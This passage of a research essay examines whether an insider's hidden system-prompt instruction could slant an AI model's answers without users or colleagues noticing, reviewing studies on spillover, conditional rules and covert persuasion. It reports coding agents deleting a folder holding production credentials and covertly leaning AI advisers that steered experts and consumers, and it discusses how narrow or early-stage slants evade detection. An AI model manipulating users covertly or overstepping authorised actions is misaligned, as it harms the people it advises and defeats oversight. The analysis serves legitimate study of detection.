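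Prohibitions are a special case because they have to name what they forbid. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models prompts that forbade a particular word, then measured the word's probability. In most of the models, the word was more probable soon after the prohibition than after a long stretch of filler text. The effect was minimal or reversed in GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models tested. The prohibition itself may not be responsible, since merely mentioning a word also makes it more probable. The researchers measured probabilities rather than finished answers, so the models might rarely have used the word.

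In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe scenes such as an Arctic environment. The model mentioned the target concept, such as a white bear, in 10 percent of answers when they gave no instruction about it, and in none when they prohibited it. The zero may understate how often the model broke the prohibition, because the researchers excluded answers that did so from their analyses of suppression. The remaining answers were still slightly closer in meaning to the prohibited concept than answers written with no instruction about it. When the researchers prohibited self-harm as a topic, for example, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

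So prohibitions may leave traces, but the traces were small here, and a successful prohibition is usually invisible in an unrelated answer. Someone asking about visas doesn't expect to read about goblins, so they won't notice if the model has been told not to mention them. By contrast, an instruction to bring something up adds visible text wherever the model misapplies it.

### Do newer models spill less?

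No one appears to have made the comparison that would settle this. It would require giving successive models, up to those of 2026, the same instructions and the same unrelated questions, and scoring the answers the same way.

The partial comparisons show no clear trend. Gonen and colleagues found no steady improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which scored 74, 71 and 77 percent on one measure of leakage. In the preference test, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1. Feng and colleagues concluded that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the smallest of their four models, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest, at 6 percent.

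As models improve, blunt instructions could show up in unrelated answers less often or more often. A more capable model should be better at recognising that a question about packing for Norway has nothing to do with an airline promotion, but it may also be better at finding a way to mention the airline.

### The goblins, which came from training

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a cause other than a strange line in the system prompt. It was reasonable to suspect such a line, because one had led Grok to bring up South Africa in unrelated answers.

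Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which OpenAI says partly explained the quirk. But the company traced the main cause to a reward it had used in training to encourage the personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the reward gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs for the same problem without them. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt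 as with it. OpenAI thinks later rounds of training on the model's own outputs reinforced the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed the goblins while testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added the rule against goblins, raccoons and pigeons to the prompt.

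OpenAI therefore added the prompt rule after the habit appeared, to suppress it. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the rule appeared twice in the prompt, so OpenAI may have doubted that stating it once was enough. The company gives no figures for how well the rule works, and the whole diagnosis rests on its own data.

If OpenAI is right, irrelevant content in a chatbot's answers doesn't prove that someone edited the prompt. The case also complicates Guzdial's contrast between crude prompt edits and careful changes to a model's weights. Here a developer changed the weights with a reward that applied under one condition, and the resulting habit spread beyond that condition. A more careful change might have kept the habit from spreading, but changing the weights doesn't guarantee that.

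*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that Claude models also picked up habits in training that appear in the wrong situations. When the researchers added Anthropic's published system prompts, these failures became much rarer but didn't disappear. Evidently, a system prompt can reduce irrelevant behaviour as well as cause it.

### Small rates and large audiences

OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. The company saw a problem only when there were many. The same applies to spillover from a prompt, so its rate has to be considered together with the number of answers a chatbot gives.

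The expected number of odd answers is the spillover rate multiplied by the number of unrelated answers. A million unrelated answers will include about 1,000 odd ones at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about one at a rate of 1 in a million.

What individual users see is another matter. Suppose that the million answers go to 100,000 people, who each get ten.

| Spillover rate | Odd answers in a million | People who get at least one | People who get two or more |
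|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 65,100 | 26,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,600 | 430 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 996 | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Calculated on the assumption that every unrelated answer has the same, independent chance of going wrong.*

If 1 in 1,000 answers is odd, almost everyone affected sees only one, so hardly anyone in private chats would have a pattern to recognise. Grok's replies were public, so people could have caught the May 2025 edit as quickly as they did even if only a small share of the replies had gone wrong.

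We can't tell which row of the table describes a typical blunt instruction, because none of these experiments measured the spillover rate of a live system prompt. The assumption of equal chances is also unrealistic, because an instruction to promote an airline is more likely to affect answers about luggage than answers about pasta. The odd answers would probably cluster among people planning trips, who would have a better chance of seeing the pattern than the table suggests but would also find a mention of an airline less strange.

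## Can an instruction be confined to the answers it is meant to change?

Operators routinely give their assistants conditional rules. Codex's prompt bans mentioning goblins unless a query clearly calls for them. Neumann and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that makes a model add disclaimers when people ask about health. If every such rule also affected unrelated answers, tax advice and recipes would come with health disclaimers, and a 25,000-word prompt full of special cases would make an assistant unusable.

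So spillover must be avoidable for some instructions. It's less clear how often an instruction's conditions fail, and whether an operator can limit a slant as effectively as a disclaimer.

### How reliably models follow conditions

A model can learn to check whether a condition holds. *Test, then Route* (2026) studied rules of the form "if this is true of the input, do A, otherwise do B", which are common in deployed prompts. Some of the model's layers, which are successive stages of calculation, computed whether the condition held, and later layers selected the action. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, applied one realistic rule of this kind correctly 96.4 percent of the time.

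Real prompts are messier, and models follow the conditional rules in them less reliably than the plain ones. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, wrote requests to go with the system prompts of 50 applications and checked whether 15 models obeyed each rule. The models followed between 46 and 60 percent of the plain rules, but only 24 to 42 percent of the conditional ones. GPT-4o, for example, followed 58 percent of the plain rules and 35 percent of the conditional ones.

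These figures from Qi and colleagues measure whether models followed a conditional rule when its condition was met, not whether the rule spilled over into other answers. A model that ignored every conditional rule would have scored zero with no spillover. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025.

Newer models do much better when the boundary is obvious. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write documents in which each rule applied to a single section, such as a rule to write that section in German. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on these tasks but only 0.71 on tasks where every rule covered the whole response, even though those tasks had far fewer rules. The weaker GPT-5 nano scored lower on rules about sections (0.59) than on rules about the whole response (0.71).

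The high scores show that a strong model can follow a rule meant for one section, but they don't show whether the rule also affects other sections. Goldstein and colleagues checked each rule only in the section it belonged to, so a model that carried on in German into the next section would have received the same score for that rule.

Errors in the other direction do occur. *SafePyramid* (2026) gave models written content policies and analysed their mistakes. When the policies included exceptions, models often applied one because a single phrase looked related to it, and missed context showing that it did not apply. They also struggled to decide when conditional rules in unfamiliar policies took effect. *ContextAdapt* found few errors of either kind with professional rules, but models' behaviour could depend on details that should not have mattered. Raising or lowering the stakes of a scenario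 changed the share of appropriate responses by 10.3 percentage points on average, even though the same professional rule applied.

The results differ so much partly because some tests tell the model more clearly than others when an instruction applies. In *LIFT*, a heading told the model where each rule applied. GPT-5 did badly in the preference test by Feng and colleagues, where it had to decide for itself whether a user's taste was relevant. A condition such as "questions about flights" probably falls between the two, because most questions are clearly about flights or clearly not, but some, such as how to get from Oslo to Bergen, are ambiguous. Much of the spillover therefore seems to come from missing or vague limits, though better limits are unlikely to remove all of it.

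### Removing a written limit

Deleting a limit is another way to find out how much it matters. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave programming agents harmless jobs and counted how often they did something unauthorised. One job was to tidy a folder that held some rubbish, two project files and the only copy of a company's production credentials. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything in the folder.

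The researchers ran 76 such tasks in two versions, identical except that one included a passage stating what the user's consent covered.

| Model running inside Claude Code | Overstepped with the passage | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

*Results from Qu and colleagues for the 76 paired tasks.*

Playtech.ro covered the result in the first row in *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, which describes the deleted text as a single sentence, but the paper calls it a block. The 0 and 17.1 percent figures are for GLM-4.6, which Anthropic did not make, though Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar rise.

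These numbers probably overstate the usual effect. The researchers picked the 76 tasks by hand and call the result an upper bound for sensitive cases. They also built a set of 500 tasks that varied five features at once, including how clearly the prompt stated the limits. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4 percent of the tasks with no stated limit and 11.8 percent of those with an explicit one, a difference that could be due to chance.

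It mattered more whether the agent's software stops to ask permission. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of the 500 tasks inside Claude Code, which the researchers ran with its confirmation prompts switched off, and in 1.1 percent inside OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. An insider who can edit only the system prompt has to rely on written limits, and models sometimes disregard even explicit ones. Playtech.ro describes a test reported by Anthropic in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to fill in a form and stop before sending it, but sent it, apparently because it expected another confirmation page.

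The consent experiment is only loosely comparable to a slanted chatbot. The passage was in the user's request rather than the system prompt, and it restricted an agent's actions rather than the subjects it gave opinions on. But the experiment shows that, at least in some situations, a written limit can prevent most of the unwanted behaviour.

### A description of the user in the system prompt

*Position is Power* comes closer to the case of a slanted opinion. Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, that the user belonged to a particular group, such as socialists, Christians or people with a chronic illness. They asked for a 200-word description of each of 50 groups and used a separate program to score how negative the descriptions were.

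To measure how much the description of a group depended on who was asking, they took the gap between each group's most negative and least negative scores across the audiences, then averaged these gaps over the 50 groups. The table shows the average with the information in the system prompt minus the average with it in the user's message. Zero would mean that the average gap was the same in both cases.

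| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |

*Differences reported by Neumann and colleagues.*

In every model but GPT-4o-mini, descriptions depended more on the audience when the system prompt identified it than when the user's message did. The difference was larger in the bigger model of each pair. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists serve to maintain a status quo that exploits workers. When the user's message did, the model described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from both left and right.

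The experiment can't show that position alone made the difference, despite the paper's title. The system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", which the user's message did not. That instruction may have caused some or all of the extra slant. For the question of manipulation, though, the size of the change matters more than its cause, and two short sentences in a system prompt were enough to alter how a model described a political group.

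The change also affected decisions unrelated to the user's identity. In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as allocating organs for transplant. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, five of the six, information in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than the same information in the user's message did. In one transplant scenario, the system prompt identified the user as Black, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave its ranking in an imitation of Black American dialect, which any user would have noticed.

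Many of the slanted descriptions were also easy to recognise, because most answers openly addressed the identity, with openings like "From a Socialist perspective". The instruction changed the substance of the answers but was often obvious from the wording, so this is weak evidence that a system prompt can steer a model unnoticed. However, all six models are from 2024, and nobody was trying to make the slant subtle.

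### Small changes of wording

An older experiment shows that a prompt can steer a model without looking suspicious. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025) replaced a few words in users' prompts with synonyms and measured how often the model then mentioned a chosen target, such as a brand or political party. In the most extreme case, the share of answers that mentioned the target rose by 78 percentage points.

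They then ran a user study about shopping, in which half the participants received altered prompts and half received the originals. Participants could not tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Those who received altered prompts were more likely to notice the target brand in the answers but did not become suspicious.

Users saw these prompts and sent them themselves, and Lin and colleagues explicitly assumed that the attacker could not insert a system prompt. Such an attacker's altered wording affects only the request that contains it, but the attacker has to persuade someone to use it every time. An insider's system prompt reaches everyone automatically, so the difficulty is keeping it from affecting most answers. It's also unclear whether a synonym would have much effect among the thousands of words in a commercial system prompt.

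Newer models' answers still depend on how people phrase their questions. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) collected 14,400 answers from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some prompts stated a belief and then asked a question about it, while others openly asked the model to support or challenge the belief. The models tended to answer in the direction the prompt suggested, even on some questions of fact. This study also tested only user prompts. Security researchers have separately studied malicious system prompts that change only the answers to chosen questions.

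### Narrowness costs reach

Narrowing an instruction reduces the number of answers it can slant. It can also make unintended changes a larger share of the instruction's effects, because fewer answers are meant to change and the model may not be any better at recognising them.

Suppose the travel company's assistant gives a million answers, and the airline instruction works in 80 percent of the answers it targets. The table shows three versions of the instruction at two spillover rates.

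| Questions targeted | Answers targeted | Slanted as intended | Stray answers at 1 in 100 | Stray answers at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flights | 100,000 | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90 |
| Flights to one country | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 99 |
| Flights on one route | 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 100 |

*All figures are invented or calculated from invented figures.*

At a spillover rate of 1 in 100, the broadest instruction produces about nine intended answers for every stray one. The narrowest produces about 12 stray answers for every intended one, which would make it less useful to the insider and easier to notice for its size. At 1 in 10,000, even the narrowest produces eight intended answers for every stray one.

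The fixed rates leave out a possible benefit of narrow instructions. If stray answers mostly occur on questions close to the intended ones, as the errors in *SafePyramid* suggest, a model that misapplied an instruction about flights from Oslo to Rome would probably do so when someone asked about flights from Oslo to Milan. Narrowing an instruction might therefore lead to fewer absurd answers, even if the total number of stray answers stayed high.

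A narrow instruction slants fewer answers, and how much that matters depends on its purpose. An airline would gain little from eight hundred slanted answers in a million, and few political campaigns would gain much from an assistant that favoured their side only in answers about one local bridge. But a company that wanted a single large contract might need to influence only a handful of people.

### Why a confined instruction may not stay confined

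The same words can have different effects in different models. Neumann and colleagues' wording produced almost the same results in both positions in GPT-4o-mini, but very different results in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across Qu and colleagues' 500 tasks, switching only the model inside Claude Code changed the rate of overstepping by up to 15.9 points. After an operator upgrades its model, an instruction that had changed only the intended answers might start to change others, or stop working.

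A slant, such as favouring one party, may also be harder to impose than an ordinary rule, because it goes against any habit of balance the model learned in training. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 model versions in programming tools, and all of them did worse on rules that opposed their usual behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 85.9 percent of rules overall and 78.6 percent of those that went against its defaults.

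Instructions barely change some habits. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a GPT-4o chatbot that guided people through reflection exercises. Its prompt included an instruction not to be overly agreeable, yet it validated what users said in 51.7 percent of its turns. In an earlier study with a milder caution, the figure was 84 percent. The firmer wording may have helped, but the participants were also different. Another instruction, included in only one of the two prompts, made no difference.

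Instructions can also weaken in long conversations, perhaps because the model has to weigh them against more and more other text. Adding rules to a single request has a similar effect on weak models. When Goldstein and colleagues added rules elsewhere in a document, GPT-5 nano's score on a given section fell by an average of 5.5 percent with each increase in the number of rules, compared with 1.5 percent for GPT-5.5.

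Finally, the model may refuse the instruction or reveal it. Neumann and colleagues told their models not to refuse, so their results don't measure how often the models would otherwise have refused. A single answer that revealed the instruction, as Grok's seemed to in May 2025, could expose an otherwise well-confined manipulation if someone posted it publicly.

### What testing before release can remove

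Testing can remove the most obvious faults. A few ordinary questions would reveal an instruction that put South Africa into answers about baseball, and its author could then narrow it or give up.

Rare faults are much harder to rule out. Suppose a tester asks *n* unrelated questions and finds nothing odd. If the true spillover rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so rates up to about 3/*n* remain reasonably plausible. After 3,000 clean answers, the rate could still be about 1 in 1,000.

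Even that calculation holds only if the test questions resemble what users will ask. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) notes that GPT-5 scored 95.9 percent on a standard instruction-following test, but questions whether such scores carry over to requests that mean the same thing but are worded slightly differently. Real users also write in several languages, paste in long documents and return to a subject after 40 messages about something else. A test covers some of this at best, and an insider hiding the edit from colleagues may have little chance to run a large one.

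A clean test before release doesn't show what the hidden instruction will do after later changes, such as a hot fix that interacts with it or a switch to a new model. A colleague who reads the prompt can also find the instruction, even if it changes only the intended answers.

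## Do people notice when an assistant favours one side?

If an insider keeps an instruction from affecting unrelated answers, and no colleague reads the prompt, only the people who get the slanted answers can notice the slant.

Some slants are easy to catch, such as a misquoted fare that a traveller can check on the airline's website. A traveller can't catch framing this way, because it steers judgement through emphasis, order and word choice while the stated facts stay accurate. For example, the assistant might describe the favoured airline as punctual on four flights out of five and its rival as late on one flight out of five. The first airline sounds better, although the two records are identical.

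Most experiments on slanted assistants measure how far the assistant changes what people choose or believe, which is different from whether they notice the slant. Someone can notice that an assistant keeps praising an airline and still book it because the flight suits them, or miss the praise and book a rival because it is cheaper. A large effect on people's choices therefore doesn't show that they were unaware of the slant. Researchers have to ask them to find that out, and asking can itself make people suspect a slant they hadn't noticed.

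### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a secretly edited assistant, in which a hidden system prompt made the assistant favour one side. The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, published a summary on 27 October 2026 as *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*.

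The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend rolling it out to every farm or discontinuing it. Each spent about an hour on the task with the model Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study.

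Four choices along the way had no single right answer. For each analyst and each choice, a coin toss set the agent's lean, meaning which of two defensible options it would favour, and the hidden prompt told the agent to argue for that option. The prompt also told the agent to stay honest, not to distort the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. A fifth toss set its lean on the final recommendation.

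The analysts chose the option the agents favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if the agents had had no influence. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options for each choice, and *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, from the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, gives the separate results.

| Choice | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's side | Implied effect of the lean |
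|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | By production, or each farm equally | 90% | 80 points |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences between farms, or comparing changes over time | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | All members, or only enrolled farms | 81% | 62 points |

*Options from Turner, shares from Obozrevatel. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the coin tosses split evenly.*

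The last column corrects for luck, since an analyst who ignored the agent would still match it half the time. It estimates how much the share choosing an option rose when the agent favoured that option instead of the other. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate a rise of 72 percentage points for the four choices together. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72 percent of the choices. In the other 28 percent, the analysts would have chosen the same option anyway, and half of those choices matched the agent by luck, so 86 percent of all choices matched it.

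In 77 percent of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal people encounter pulls their later judgements towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974.

Some analysts took a side before hearing the agent's. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent then argued for the opposite side, compared with 6 percent when it agreed with them. These percentages probably rest on few cases. Fifty analysts made 200 of these decisions in total, so if the agent went first in 77 percent of them, at most about 46 remain. Still, the difference is too large to plausibly be chance.

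### What the analysts missed

KIberblick reports that none of the 50 analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views. With a sample of that size, the result is still compatible with a true rate of suspicion of up to about 6 percent. Among 100,000 similar users, several thousand might therefore suspect an instruction, though they would have no proof.

But the agent openly recommended an option and gave its reasons, so the analysts could see which side it favoured, though not that a coin toss had decided the side. They clearly failed to trace the lean to an instruction, but it's less clear that they failed to notice the lean.

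The analysts may have noticed the recommendation without recognising how one-sided the case for it was. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39 percent of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Someone who thinks of the agent as a knowledgeable colleague may expect it to have opinions and argue for them.

This makes the study's headline number weaker evidence about framing than it appears. An assistant that openly recommends yield per hectare is not steering people through word choice. If it only described one measure more warmly than the other, without stating a preference, its bias might be harder to notice but might also persuade fewer people. The experiment didn't test this, so it doesn't show how hiding the preference would change the assistant's influence.

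After the task, the analysts had to justify their choices. In at least one answer, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, while only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues counted any mention of the agent towards the 15 percent, although Mediafax describes this group as people who credited the agent with their arguments.

People who justify a decision normally give reasons without saying who first suggested them, so the rest had not necessarily forgotten where their arguments came from. An analyst who had learned the same argument from a textbook probably wouldn't have mentioned the textbook. Trained analysts could also have thought of some of these arguments without help, although that doesn't explain the nearly verbatim ones. The omission matters most to people who read the analysts' work, such as managers, because they have no way of knowing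 that an assistant supplied the justification.

The analysts were poor judges of how much the agent had influenced them. In the final questionnaire, 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced this group about as much as it had influenced those who acknowledged its leading role. Analysts who had followed the agent's lean every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

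### Did they have good reason to follow it?

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's intellectual independence. This is fair, because both options were defensible by design, so an analyst who agreed with the agent was not making a mistake. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along".

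The analysts may also have had some reason to trust the agent. Of the 11 who chose to work without it, six made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The 11 also took longer, with a median time of 90 minutes instead of 65. Mediafax cautions that they were less experienced on average, so the agent may not explain the whole difference. But if an assistant writes correct code all morning, it's reasonable to give some weight to its opinion about which farms to include. That trust would also help an insider who had slanted the opinion.

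Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately made the leans strong so that they could measure the effect. An ordinary agent might push less hard, but it would not necessarily be neutral. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs, so an analyst who noticed a lean could easily have mistaken it for the model's usual preference.

The study has other limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, and they tested only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had no more than two years of experience in analysis. People might resist the agent's influence more in a field they know well. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that this influence did not reliably vary with research experience,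 self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI. With 50 participants, though, the study could have detected only large differences between groups.

### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

The analysts followed the agent much less closely when they had to recommend what the cooperative should do. When the agent favoured rolling out the service, 54 percent recommended the rollout, compared with 36 percent when it favoured discontinuing the service.

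The difference of 18 percentage points could be due to chance. With about 25 analysts on each side, the margin of error is roughly 27 points in either direction. TecnoAndroid explains that the formal test used a broader measure of the recommendation, which allowed for a third answer. The test gave a p-value of 0.037 without adjustments and 0.069 in the main model, which accounted for some of the participants' characteristics. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the lean had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Both p-values cover only differences in the expected direction. Including the opposite direction would roughly double them, putting both above 0.05.

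Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, but it was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.110).

The agent probably had less room to persuade at this stage, because the analysts now had an estimate of the productivity gain to compare with the cooperative board's threshold of about 3 to 4 percent. But the earlier choices had affected that estimate. If, to use invented figures, the service raised crop yield per hectare by 5 percent and yield per operating cost by 2 percent, it would pass on the first measure and fail on the second. An analyst who had already accepted one of these measures would reach the corresponding result without further persuasion.

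In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted which of the two policies each analyst would recommend, using only the way the agents had leaned on the four earlier choices. They were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82 percent figure is imprecise because there were at most 50 recommendations to predict. But if it is roughly right, much of the agent's influence on the recommendation came through the analysts' earlier choices.

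Anyone who checked only the last step would see a recommendation that followed from the numbers. KIberblick makes a similar point about software review, where looking for errors won't reveal a slanted choice between two acceptable designs. Slanting the earlier steps is more useful to a manipulator than openly pushing for a final answer, which the analysts seem to have resisted better.

### Advisers that recommended the worse option

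None of the analysts' options was wrong, but people can also overlook bad advice. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published an experiment on this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. The blog Nonalgorithmic describes the experiment in *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

The 233 participants considered everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options, consulted an AI adviser, and rated them again. One adviser was neutral. Another had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and a third had the same objective and established influence techniques.

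The two advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds that people would prefer an inferior option by roughly five to eight times. If 10 percent of people would otherwise have preferred it (odds of 1 to 9), multiplying the odds by five would raise that share to 36 percent, and multiplying them by eight would raise it to 47 percent. The actual shifts were as large as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 points for emotional ones.

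Afterwards, most people still called these advisers helpful:

| Type of decision | Neutral adviser | Two advisers with a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% |
| Emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

*Participants who called their adviser helpful, as reported by Nonalgorithmic.*

Helpfulness ratings are only an indirect measure of whether participants noticed the bias. A customer can find a salesperson helpful while knowing that the salesperson earns a commission. The lower ratings may mean that some participants sensed something wrong, particularly with financial decisions, where the two advisers scored 11 to 19 points below the neutral one. They may also mean only that participants liked the advice less. In the emotional scenarios, one of the two advisers scored almost as well as the neutral one.

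These advisers also went beyond framing. The inferior financial options included a product that did not exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. A participant who could look things up might have caught the first. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than Anthropic's of the harm a slanted adviser can do, but we can learn less from it about advice in which every statement is true.

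People can also feel confident in wrong answers that an AI suggested. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments with 3,132 participants, released in July 2026 by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. They did so much less often when the researchers showed them deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying participants for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

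### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An assistant that completes people's sentences can steer them without appearing to give advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. A separate group of 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers completed a survey about their own attitudes.

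The assistant moved both the posts and the opinions people gave in the survey towards its side. The survey result is more important, because people could leave a suggestion in a post out of laziness without believing it. But both results measure influence, and neither shows whether the writers realised that the suggestions all favoured the same side.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how this can happen to people who are paying attention. Its participants used their judgement throughout and accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already selected which ideas they saw. They also reworked its text in their own tone and with their own experiences, which built its framing into their reasoning. The paper presents this as an account of the writing process and says that it does not strictly establish causes.

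A person can check every suggestion carefully and still end up agreeing with the side the assistant favours. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a proposal and ten against it, and an assistant offers only the ten in favour. A fair-minded writer might accept eight, reject two, and feel they had been quite critical.

*Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) examined whether writers noticed bias in a system that suggested mostly positive or mostly negative phrases. The researchers interviewed participants who had used it to review films. Those whose opinion of the film matched the slant of the suggestions did not realise that the system was biased. One who had given a film 9 stars noticed the bias only after the interviewer mentioned it, and then remarked that none of the suggestions had been negative.

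People can notice a slant and still misread it. Another writer, when asked about the mostly negative suggestions, had assumed that the system knew the film was bad. The analysts in Anthropic's study may have reasoned the same way about an agent that kept favouring one statistical method.

Writers did notice the bias when their own opinion differed from the system's. This is evidence against the claim that people never notice, although it comes from interviews with individual writers, and the film reviews were a low-stakes task. It also suggests that people who firmly disagree with a slant are the most likely to notice it. People who already agree may miss it because they have nothing to object to, but it can't change their minds by much. The analysts often belonged to neither group, because they hadn't formed an opinion before the agent gave them one, and a manipulator could sway such people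 most easily.

### Knowing about a distortion and keeping it

Even people who learn of a distortion may accept it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Another 11,091 people, who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI, judged the writers. The writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged when they used AI.

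Many of the writers objected to these changes when they learned about them, but still preferred the AI-assisted text. Röttger and colleagues used their data to train reward models, which score a language model's outputs, and designed them to discourage the distortions people disliked. This reduced the distortions, but users accepted the text less often.

Nobody had told the AI in this experiment to favour a side, so the distortions were side effects of its usual way of writing. Still, the result shows more clearly than the others that noticing distortion may not stop it from influencing people. The writers knew about the distortions, but this made little difference to their choice. Their readers had less chance of noticing because they saw only the finished text. In a further test with 8,798 readers, people trusted AI-assisted writers more and found AI writing more persuasive when it was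 more distorted.

A warning label might therefore do less than its supporters hope, because people could know that an assistant has a slant and still accept the slanted text, especially if it is well written. Under the proposals in Anthropic's study, an agent could instead make the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. Users can also ask for the other side's best argument. These remedies seem sensible, but the experiment didn't test them, and an insider who controls the system prompt would have no reason to include them.

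### Comparison as an explanation

Most of the people who noticed a slant had something to compare it with. The film reviewers had their own opinion of the film. The users who complained about Grok's rightward tilt in July 2025 could compare its answers with earlier ones, and the Times reporters could compare its answers under several prompts.

Each of Anthropic's analysts worked with a single agent on a single dataset and did not see what an agent with the opposite lean was telling someone else. If two of them had compared notes, they might have discovered within minutes that the same model was giving opposite advice about the same farms. The shoppers Lin and colleagues studied also saw only one version, and they did not become suspicious either.

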